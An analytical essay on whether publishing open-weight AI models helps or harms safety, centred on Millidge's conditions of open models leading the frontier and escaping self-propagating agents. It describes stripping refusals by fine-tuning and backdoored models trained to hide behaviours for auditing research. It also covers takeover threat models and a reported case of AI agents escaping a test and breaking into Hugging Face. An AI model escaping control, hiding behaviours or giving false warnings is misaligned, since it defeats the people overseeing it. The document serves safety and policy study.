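# When Open-Source AI Models Would Become Net Negative for Safety: Advancing the Frontier and Self-Propagating Agents

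## Open weights, closed models and the frontier

A large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. After training, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or post them for anyone to download. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep such systems from causing serious harm, disagree about whether posting weights has helped or hurt so far, and about what would change the answer.

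Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay private, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* reserves the term "open source" for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. According to the organisation's answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, developers must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, all the training data they can legally share, and a detailed description of the rest. When volunteers checked existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo,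 Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, thinks the definition is too lax because it lets developers keep some training data secret, and that data is how a neural network gets programmed. The Open Source Initiative replies that data is not source code, and that a stricter rule would shut open source out of fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing records. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition requires.

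The label matters little for the safety dispute, because running a model, adapting it or removing its refusals requires the weights but not the training data.

### Degrees of openness

Several steps lie between a private model and a fully open one. The table follows Bengio and colleagues' scheme, except that the last example comes from the Open Source Initiative's list.

| Release option | What outsiders can do | Example |
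|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| Access by API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into their own products | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
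| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without use restrictions | All of this, for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

A developer can also limit who uses a model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than its sister model Claude Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified. Another option is staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and can still change its mind before it publishes the weights. The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account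 comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote, so it is the developer's own description.

### What publication changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and put gpt-oss-120b's downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, at more than three million a month. A hosting site can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user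 at once, whereas the developer of an open one can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch.

Closed weights can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres could not withstand the most capable attackers.

Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, so that the model refuses a request for help with a weapon, for example. A user can remove these refusals by fine-tuning, the technique developers use to adapt a model to a new job, which here means training it a little further on examples in which it complies. Researchers have tried to build refusals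 that survive fine-tuning, and often report that theirs withstand thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other teams attacked such defences, the best held for only several hundred steps of training. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker no more than a few minutes and tens of dollars.

Few people need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one competent team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

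A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In some experiments, this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and further training did not easily restore it. But one such model could still answer questions about those threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

The difference between open and closed models is partly one of degree, because users can also get around a closed model's safeguards, either with prompts known as jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. The largest open models also need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This eases concern about lone amateurs more than concern about states or organised crime.

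The developer of an open model also cannot monitor how it is used. Users reach a closed model through its developer's servers, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A downloaded model runs wherever the user chooses and sends the developer no data, so the developer does not learn of misuse, cannot trace a harm to a particular copy and cannot shut the model off. Researchers are developing hidden marks in the weights that would identify models derived from the original, but a determined user can defeat the current ones. The contrast is again only partial, because closed providers see little of what customers do with the answers they receive.

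People want open models for much the same reasons. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, generally requires access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best then available. With open weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model and attack the model with the tools real attackers would use, and nobody can withdraw it halfway through a study.

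The same fine-tuning that strips out a model's refusals can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and without outside monitoring, a hospital's records never leave the hospital. Security teams can run a model on their own machines to look for weaknesses in their systems. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and developers have built over 170,000 models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

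Nearly all of those models are far too weak to matter in the safety dispute, where the hard cases are the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

### Frontier, lag, overhang and harness

The frontier is the highest capability of any existing model, and the open frontier is the highest capability of any open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, and open-weight models held the next four.

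The frontier can also be defined for a single field, and open models can lead in one field while trailing in most others. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, entered a ranking for website code in first place but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by a wide margin on professional knowledge work.

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. If a closed model first passes a test in March and an open one in July, the lag on that test is four months. The research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of about that length across its general index in 2026. A lag of zero would mean that open models had caught up, but an open model leads only if it reaches a capability before any closed model does.

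Overhang is capability that a model already has but nobody has yet brought out. Training on a handful of examples, or letting a model reason in repeated passes, has lifted some models well above their advertised performance, and Casper and colleagues say that researchers understand overhangs poorly in open-weight models. Overhang matters more when nobody can recall the weights. A developer tests a model before release with the methods available then, but people keep finding better methods for as long as copies exist, so even a test done in good faith may understate what the model will be able to do a year later.

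A harness is the software that gives a model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. It turns the model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. The software-engineering test DeepSWE runs every model in the same harness, so differences in the surrounding software don't affect the scores. The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of its tasks, according to 凤凰网. Because a harness is ordinary code, someone can publish one without releasing any weights, or improve one without changing the model.

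### Misuse and loss of control

The debate involves two different worries, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means a person causes harm with a model. Loss of control is when a system acts outside anyone's control, whether or not anyone intended it to. Bengio and colleagues classify misuse under malicious acts and loss of control under malfunctions.

Firm evidence already links open weights to some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. There is no comparable evidence that open weights contribute to loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release amplifies because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. They still count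 it among the dangers that should lead a developer to suspend a release.

Others are concerned almost entirely with loss of control. In *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, the researcher Beren Millidge (2023) expects law and regulation to cope with misuse, as they have with other technologies, and thinks the danger to humanity as a whole comes from agents that pursue their own aims without human oversight. Much of the later disagreement follows from which of these risks people fear more. Those who fear misuse ask whether a model is good enough to help build a weapon, and may object to its release even when stronger closed models exist, while those who fear loss of control ask what an agent can do without human direction.

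Millidge argues for open release but would abandon that position in two cases, because open release would then become net negative for safety. The first is if open-weight models overtook those of the leading laboratories and began to advance the capability frontier themselves. The second is if open-source developers released code for capable agents that can escape their users and keep themselves running on the internet. A person may release such an agent on purpose, or out of curiosity, and then be unable to stop it.

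## The case that open release helps safety until two conditions are met

Millidge wrote his essay in November 2023 to challenge what he took to be the common opinion among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of them thought that publishing weights made a catastrophe more likely, and some lobbied governments to restrict it. Millidge had come to believe that year that almost every open release so far had done more good than harm. His view depended on open models trailing the leading laboratories "by a significant margin".

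### Why alignment research needs weights

Millidge starts from the guess that alignment will be solved by a long run of practical advances rather than a theoretical breakthrough. He expects these advances to come from people who experiment on real models, and most of the methods they use require the weights. In probing, a researcher trains a small program to read information from a model's internal activity. In activation addition, the researcher alters that activity while the model runs, to steer what it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give answers that people rate highly, changes the weights. Millidge thinks that someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers can do almost nothing to align it.

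He also estimates that the alignment and interpretability teams at even the largest laboratories have no more than about 50 people each, or a few hundred in all, while universities and hobbyists could supply many times that number. He concedes that laboratory researchers may get more done per person, but says they tend to pursue the same ideas because they work in large teams and follow each other closely, while outsiders try a wider range of things. These are impressions, and he offers no count of people or papers to support them.

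Open weights also help people who want to make models more capable, so the argument depends on the claim that closing models would slow alignment more than capabilities. Millidge argues that capabilities researchers can manage without other people's weights. They can collect data and test new designs themselves, companies can build products on a closed model's API, and profits can pay for the work. Alignment researchers outside the laboratories have less money and no substitute for the weights. He concedes that open models speed up progress by drawing more people into machine learning, but thinks his opponents overestimate this. He doesn't measure either effect, and this is probably the weakest step in the argument.

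He imagines a decree in 2019 that stopped everyone from publishing large new models. The last big open language model would have been Google's BERT, and researchers would not have had GPT-2, Llama or the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some work would have continued, because people had already done a surprising amount of probing on BERT and had studied the inner workings of image classifiers. But the field would have lost almost all its recent interpretability research on large language models, which relied on GPT-2 and Llama. That research includes advances in sparse coding, a way of separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Small groups outside the laboratories contributed a good deal to those advances. The field would also have lost the many outside experiments with RLHF in the eight months after Llama came out.

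The thought experiment is a little lopsided. Millidge lists what alignment would have lost but makes no similar list for capabilities, and he doesn't ask whether laboratories facing such a decree would have given outside researchers private access instead. He doubts that a model as weak as GPT-2 would have been enough to solve alignment, though he says that if everyone could coordinate, the best course would probably have been to pause at about the level of GPT-3 and learn what they could from it.

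### Does safety research still depend on open weights?

*Modelpedia* (2026) is an automated catalogue of 1,026 findings about AI models, drawn from papers at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025. Most of the findings are correlational, meaning that researchers measured and compared models without changing anything inside them. When researchers did intervene in a model, or directly observed a pattern in how it worked, they mostly used open models. The catalogue covers research on models in general, not just safety research, and a language model checked the entries. Still, this reliance on open models is consistent with the conclusion of *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluation, comparison and interpretability research.

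Open weights also let one team build on another's work. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours into open Llama and Qwen models, along with a tendency not to confess to them, so that others could test whether their auditing methods would find the behaviours. Researchers with only API access could not have given the altered models to anyone else. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used the Qwen models to test a new method. It screened thirteen of them and kept the seven that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen model did. The method worked on all seven.

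Safety researchers at closed laboratories use open models too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented and tested training methods against ten failings, such as deception and flattery. Two of the three authors have Anthropic affiliations, and the agents ran on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. But the main experiments used small open models from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo families. The best methods reduced all ten failings and also worked on larger open models. The team then tried the approach on an early version of Opus 4.8, which outsiders could not have done.

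The same experiment raises a doubt about Millidge's argument from headcount. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the team doesn't consider the comparison fair. But if agents take over much of the tinkering, the number of people outside the laboratories will matter less than Millidge supposed. Outsiders can also rent similar agents, and each training run took only about half an hour on one chip, but they would still need open models to experiment on.

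A more serious doubt is whether safety researchers need the largest open models. Most of the models in these studies are small, with between two and fourteen billion parameters, and the largest open model that Chen and colleagues trained had 72 billion. In the discussion under Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025), one commenter argued that safety researchers had barely touched the full DeepSeek R1, although they used a small model derived from it. On this view, publishing the best small model and publishing the best model of any size are separate decisions, and most of the safety benefit comes from the small one. Someone predicted in reply that researchers would move to bigger models as the tools improved. The studies above suggest that the commenter was mostly right, at least so far. This supports Millidge's account of the past more than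 it supports publishing the next very large model.

Greenblatt thinks the safety benefit of open release would shrink substantially if closed developers gave safety researchers better access to their models. One possible template is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US public service that lets researchers examine the internals of large models running on its machines. It hosts open-weight models, but a closed developer could in principle offer similar access without releasing its weights.

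This research reduces the danger from the leading laboratories only if they use it. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards first developed on open models. This matters for Millidge's case because he thinks almost all the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) comes from the leading laboratories.

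### The two conditions

Millidge thinks open release would become net negative if open models were "pushing the capabilities frontier directly" and outcompeting those of the leading laboratories. Until then, open developers are only working on capabilities that closed laboratories have already explored. If they took the lead, they would be the first to develop new capabilities, and nobody could recall the weights if those capabilities turned out to be dangerous.

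Matching the best closed models would not be enough. Millidge doesn't say how broad a lead would have to be, so it is unclear whether he would worry about an open model that leads in a single field, as Kimi K3 did in website code. The word "outcompeting" suggests a general lead, but he might worry more about a lead only in hacking or AI research than about a general lead that excluded both.

Open models may never meet this condition, because a company that took the lead might stop publishing its models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026) predicts this about Chinese laboratories. Training is expensive and open models almost certainly don't pay for themselves, so companies publish them partly for prestige and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead. A laboratory that overtook them would have less reason to publish. This is a guess about incentives, and it may not hold for a developer that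 values openness for its own sake.

Millidge's other condition is that open-source developers release code for capable agents that "can escape their human users and survive independently on the internet". Developers could meet this condition before any agent had escaped, because it concerns what the published code can do. It doesn't require a frontier model either. Millidge expects that the laboratories would probably have even more capable agents by then, though perhaps under better control.

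He says that the risks would be extremely obvious at that point and that people should control them directly, but he doesn't say who should do this or how. Their being obvious may not help much if people discover what an agent can do only after its code and weights are public, because others will already have copies. To use either condition as a rule, someone would have to test for it before release.

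### Overhangs and the missing margin

Before stating the two conditions, Millidge describes another way open models could become dangerous. Suppose an open model is close behind the frontier and has large overhangs. Because far more people use it and tinker with it, they might draw out its latent capabilities much faster than a closed lab draws out those of its own model. The open model could then improve faster than its closed rivals.

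Millidge later dismisses a similar-sounding objection, that publishing a model brings out its dangerous hidden abilities sooner. He calls this a poor argument because someone will eventually exploit such an overhang, and the real mistake is creating it. He compares relying on nobody finding it to relying on secrecy to protect insecure software.

These two passages are hard to reconcile. In the first, the danger comes entirely from how fast people use up an overhang, but in the second, speed hardly matters because the outcome is the same. The best way to reconcile them is to assume that speed matters only near the frontier. If an open model is years behind, its overhangs lead to abilities that closed models already have, so finding them early changes little. But the overhangs of a model only a few months behind may lead to new abilities, and speed then affects who gets them first. On this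 reading, overhangs are a second way to meet the frontier condition, and a model could meet it some time after its release.

The dismissal still goes too far, because defenders can use the time to patch software or prepare for an attack, even when the outcome is certain. The comparison with insecure software is also weaker than it looks, because exposing a flaw in a program helps its maker fix it, but a developer can't fix a model's weights after publishing them.

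The size of the margin therefore matters, but Millidge never puts a number on it. He writes that the open-source community had not advanced far beyond GPT-3, then about three years old, so he may have had a gap of years in mind. Epoch AI put the average gap for 2026 at about four months. The safe margin depends on the overhangs. If outsiders can add eight months' worth of progress to an open model while a closed laboratory makes three, they would erase a four-month lag but not a two-year one. Nobody has good estimates of how much outsiders can add, so it is hard to say whether the essay's premise still holds.

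### Misuse and misaligned agents

Neither condition concerns misuse, because Millidge thinks only misaligned agents could end humanity. He accepts that language models help people run scams, spread propaganda and commit crimes, but he sees these as larger versions of harms that societies have always had to handle. He fears coherent agents, which consistently pursue their own goals, and he compares creating a population of them to building a new intelligent species that competes with ours. He thought the language models of 2023 were nothing like such a species, so releasing them openly increased misuse, which humanity would survive, while speeding up work on the risk that misaligned agents would end humanity.

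Greenblatt tried to weigh the benefits of open release against a harm that is enormous but falls well short of extinction. He guessed that if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 people a year would die on average, mostly because of a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. He concluded that open weights would probably still do more good than harm, because they help outside safety research and show the public what AI can do. But he would not campaign for such releases, because the harm is more certain than the benefit.

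Someone can take misuse much more seriously than Millidge does and still agree with him, but only if they estimate a high chance of takeover and have some confidence that outside research would lower it. Greenblatt gives a number for the chance of takeover but relies on judgment for the effect of research. He would also turn against open release sooner than Millidge would. One of his limits, agents that can replicate and adapt on their own, is close to Millidge's condition about escape. The other is models that make AI research significantly faster, perhaps by half, which an open model could do while still behind the frontier.

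In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also expects governments to deal with misuse. He thinks criminals will use open models for hacking, possibly at a cost of billions of dollars, and that governments will then ban open weights. He expects the first AI-assisted biological attack to be small and to provoke the same reaction. But he acknowledges that such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a very large one might become possible before any small one happens.

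### Alexander's argument from the lead

Alexander is neutral on open weights, but he gives a reason to worry less about a takeover by open models. He writes that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open one for several years, and he expects this to continue. If the closed models are aligned, they would reach the abilities of a dangerous open model about six months before it did, and they could use that time to warn people, prepare defences and work out a strategy. He expects the defenders to have the advantage even after the open model arrives.

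On this view, the purpose of the margin that Millidge left vague is to give people time to prepare. That time helps only if people use it, and Alexander writes in the same essay that the public hates preparing for threats and acts only once they have struck. If he is right, governments might do little with six months of warning, and the developers of closed models would have to do most of the preparing themselves, using those models.

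He also assumes that the lead won't disappear after release. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he thought anyone with the algorithms could become a frontier laboratory. He is less worried now because, he says, people who download a model can use it but can't improve it. Millidge's worry about overhangs assumes that they can. People can improve an open model to some extent, by fine-tuning it or giving it a better harness. The disagreement is about whether they could gain six months on closed developers, who are also improving their own models.

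The argument fails if the closed models are not aligned, and Alexander says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. A misaligned model with a six-month lead might give false warnings, or none, and any defences it helped to build might serve its own ends. Alexander replies that the big companies don't have things under control anyway, so open-weights hobbyists can't ruin a safe situation. That is a much weaker claim, because open release can make an unsafe situation worse. A company that found its closed model was dangerous could try to shut it down, but nobody could do the same with an equally capable open model released six months later.

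### Millidge since 2023

Millidge does not seem to have returned to the two conditions in public. In *Do We Want Obedience Or Alignment* (2025) he asks whether an AI should obey its owners or follow its own values, but he doesn't discuss open release. He prefers values set out in a public constitution, because he is deeply pessimistic about what a small group would do with an obedient and very powerful AI. He already doubted in the 2023 essay that one company could build a dominant AI and choose good values for it. His pessimism gives him another reason to dislike a world in which only a few companies hold the best models.

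His work suggests the same. According to a Yespress profile, he is a co-founder and the chief scientist of Zyphra, an AI company. Zyphra describes its goal as "open superintelligence" and advertises "Open-source frontier intelligence". A company's slogans are poor evidence of its chief scientist's beliefs, and many firms call a model "frontier" when it is only close to the best. Taken literally, though, the goal would put open models at the frontier. If they got there ahead of the leading laboratories, Zyphra would have met the condition under which Millidge said open release becomes dangerous. He may have changed his mind since 2023, or he may think alignment will be good enough by then.

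## The case for a danger threshold below the frontier

Millidge's frontier condition depends on how open models compare with closed ones. One objection is that an open model can do harm even if better closed models exist, for example by helping someone shut down a hospital's computers.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early version of this objection in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They deliberately wrote about "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones because the frontier keeps moving, and some models that can do serious damage will fall behind it. They urged caution about releasing those models too. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms, but that developers should assume the next generation might be.

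The cost of reaching a given capability also falls over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that matching GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in June 2020 and, in theory, about $450,000 by September 2022. Running a trained model costs far less than training one. They estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost up to $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt costs at most six cents. An attacker looking for one serious flaw in a power company's software may need only a few good answers from a model.

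### Why the balance may tilt toward attackers

Open-source software gives some grounds for optimism. Publishing a program's code exposes its flaws to everyone, but this usually helps the people fixing them more than the people exploiting them. To see whether the same would hold for AI, Seger and colleagues used questions from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe. They considered whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, and whether each group could use it. They also considered how many more people would work on defences once the knowledge was public, whether good fixes exist, and how hard it is to get those fixes to everyone who needs them.

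Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. AI models are harder to fix, because researchers often can't tell which part of a model causes a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Users also have less reason to install a safety update to a model, because it often removes something they could do before, whereas a software update generally makes the program better for them.

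Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses. Later evidence is thin and mixed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. An executive from outside both companies, quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, says that OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. If this account is right, open models can matter a great deal to a defender in an emergency, but one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

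A forum post, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models ...*, criticizes forecasts of AI's next few years for ignoring open models. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a closed system in early 2028 can plan the creation of an organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. The post's author asks why, if open models are a year behind, the scenario doesn't address the risk that anyone could do this in 2029.

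Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, replied that by then far stronger systems would be monitoring for such attacks and would be able to limit the damage. When progress is that fast, he wrote, a year is so long that "it means irrelevance". He said he was not confident of this. His argument depends on the stronger systems existing, working and being held by people who will use them for defence, so it is weaker if progress is slow. The post's author makes this point about plans to slow AI down, which would delay these defences while open models kept spreading.

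On the nearer-term risk of engineered viruses, Kokotajlo doubts that many groups want to make one. He said he would be much more concerned if someone showed him that, for example, ten groups wanted to and lacked only the know-how that a language model could supply. Measuring the capabilities of frontier models cannot show how many such groups exist.

### Why open weights would cross the line sooner

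In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It rests on the premise that the developer of a closed model can assess the system as customers will use it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, while the developer of an open model has to assess the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by retraining them. Tse and colleagues would therefore treat an open model as too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

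They set the level by considering four factors together. A hypothetical example is a model that can read the code of a widely used program, find an unknown flaw and write an attack that exploits it.

The *deployment environment* consists of the setting where a model runs and the controls on its use. A company running a closed service can block requests for attack code, allow only verified security firms to use the strongest features, and tighten the rules if it notices a rise in abuse. Someone who downloads a model can run it without any of these controls.

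*Threat source* covers whoever or whatever could set off the harm. A criminal who uses the closed service has to open an account and keep it. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, from ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with as much money and computing power as the developer. Only one of these groups needs the skill to remove the model's refusals.

*Enabling capability* is what the model contributes to an attack, especially any step the attacker couldn't manage alone. Suppose filters on the closed service stop most malicious requests, so that only 2% produce a working attack, but 40% do once someone removes the safeguards and trains the model on past attacks. The open developer has to plan for the 40% rate rather than the 2% that the closed developer can assume.

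*Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. The attack does little damage if companies install patches within days and hospitals keep offline backups, and much more if they run old software for years. In the framework, a release crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable in three years. It could also be acceptable in one country and not in another, but a developer can't restrict published weights to the well-prepared countries.

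Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment rather than a formula, and a recent dispute suggests how far such judgments can differ. In late September 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. GLM-5.3 was not at the frontier, since closed models held the top eight places on the Artificial Analysis ranking by the time of the article. Z.AI had published the weights only after its own safety evaluations, so the two developers reached opposite conclusions about the same model. Both had an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic sells closed models and Z.AI wanted to publish an open one.

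The framework also departs less from the frontier test than it first appears. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and suggest lighter checks for those well below. They reason that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what people can already get easily. But people can get a closed model's abilities only through a monitored service. An open model that lags by a year could still be the best one available to an attacker who can't get past the monitoring, and on the four factors it might deserve the heaviest scrutiny.

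### How acceptable releases add up

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases over successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable by itself.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year with the help of existing models. A developer may publish a new model if it would raise the current number by no more than 8%, and each of ten successive releases raises it by 7.2%.

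| Release | Attacks a year afterwards | Attacks added by this release | Passes the 8% test? | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 7 | Yes | 7% |
| 2 | 115 | 8 | Yes | 15% |
| 5 | 142 | 10 | Yes | 42% |
| 10 | 200 | 13 | Yes | 100% |

The tenth release adds nearly twice as many attacks as the first but passes just as easily, because the test compares the increase with a larger total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating such increases as absolute numbers instead of percentages. That would help a little, since a limit of eight extra attacks per release would keep the growth from speeding up, but ten releases could still bring the total to 180.

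The bigger problem is that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If the baseline were fixed at the starting figure of 100, the second release in the table would fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares the moving baseline to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up.

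Competition can make the drift worse. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them relax their precautions once a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. One careless release could then lower the standard for everyone else. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is especially critical of judging an open release against the developer's previous one. Each open model stays in circulation and becomes part of the baseline for the next.

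A fixed baseline works best when people adopt it early. Blocking the tenth release in the example would prevent 13 attacks a year, but not the 87 that earlier releases had already added. The example also assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders cut the number of attacks by about 7% between releases, the total would stay close to 100. Nobody has real figures of this kind, so the objection shows that the test is flawed, but not that risk has actually risen.

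### Releasing once society has prepared

If the danger depends on how well society can cope, a developer could hold back a model until the defences are ready. Seger and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, saying that some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but might become safe later as society grew more resilient and safeguards improved. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise says that adaptation can make open release possible, and that without it the main way to avoid unacceptable harm is to restrict openness.

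To apply the idea, someone would have to list the threats a particular model makes easier and the defences against each. For a model with extensive knowledge of viruses, the defences might include screening by companies that make DNA to order, early detection of outbreaks and stocks of vaccines. For a model that is good at hacking, they might include patches for the flaws it can find and backups kept off the network. Until those defences are in place, selected users could still work with the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest letting only vetted researchers download the riskiest models, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data.

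Under this proposal, a lag is useful because it gives defenders time to prepare, as Alexander also argues, but release should wait until those preparations are finished, even if the lag has run out. There is little sign that they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. It lists UK government grants of up to £4 million in total for protecting society from AI risks, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a range of causes, of which AI resilience is only one. Everyone shares the benefits of preparation, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

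Holding back the weights can also slow defenders' preparations. Tse and colleagues point out that open models let defenders build protections suited to their own systems and respond faster, as Hugging Face apparently did. They think this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Giving defenders early access would avoid some of this delay, but it works better for large software companies than for the thousands of small organisations that attackers also target.

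### Thresholds that may never open

The main objection is that nobody knows how to measure such a threshold, so a developer told to wait for safety might wait forever. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger didn't expect any amount of money to change this in the foreseeable future. That month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had reached its next danger threshold.

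Experts also disagree about which danger to measure. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons from the US National Academies of Sciences and the research organisation RAND. Both found that current systems could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND looked mainly at language models and was much more alarmed. Thresholds based on the two reports could therefore lead to opposite decisions about whether to release the same model.

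Some supporters of a threshold accept that certain models may never qualify for open release. Özcan and colleagues consider whether some models will become too capable for any safe form of open release, and conclude that this could be a natural result of managing risk well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. A permanent ban on release is easier to defend for these models than for models that can hack, because defenders can fix many of the flaws a hacking model exposes and can use the same skill to find flaws themselves.

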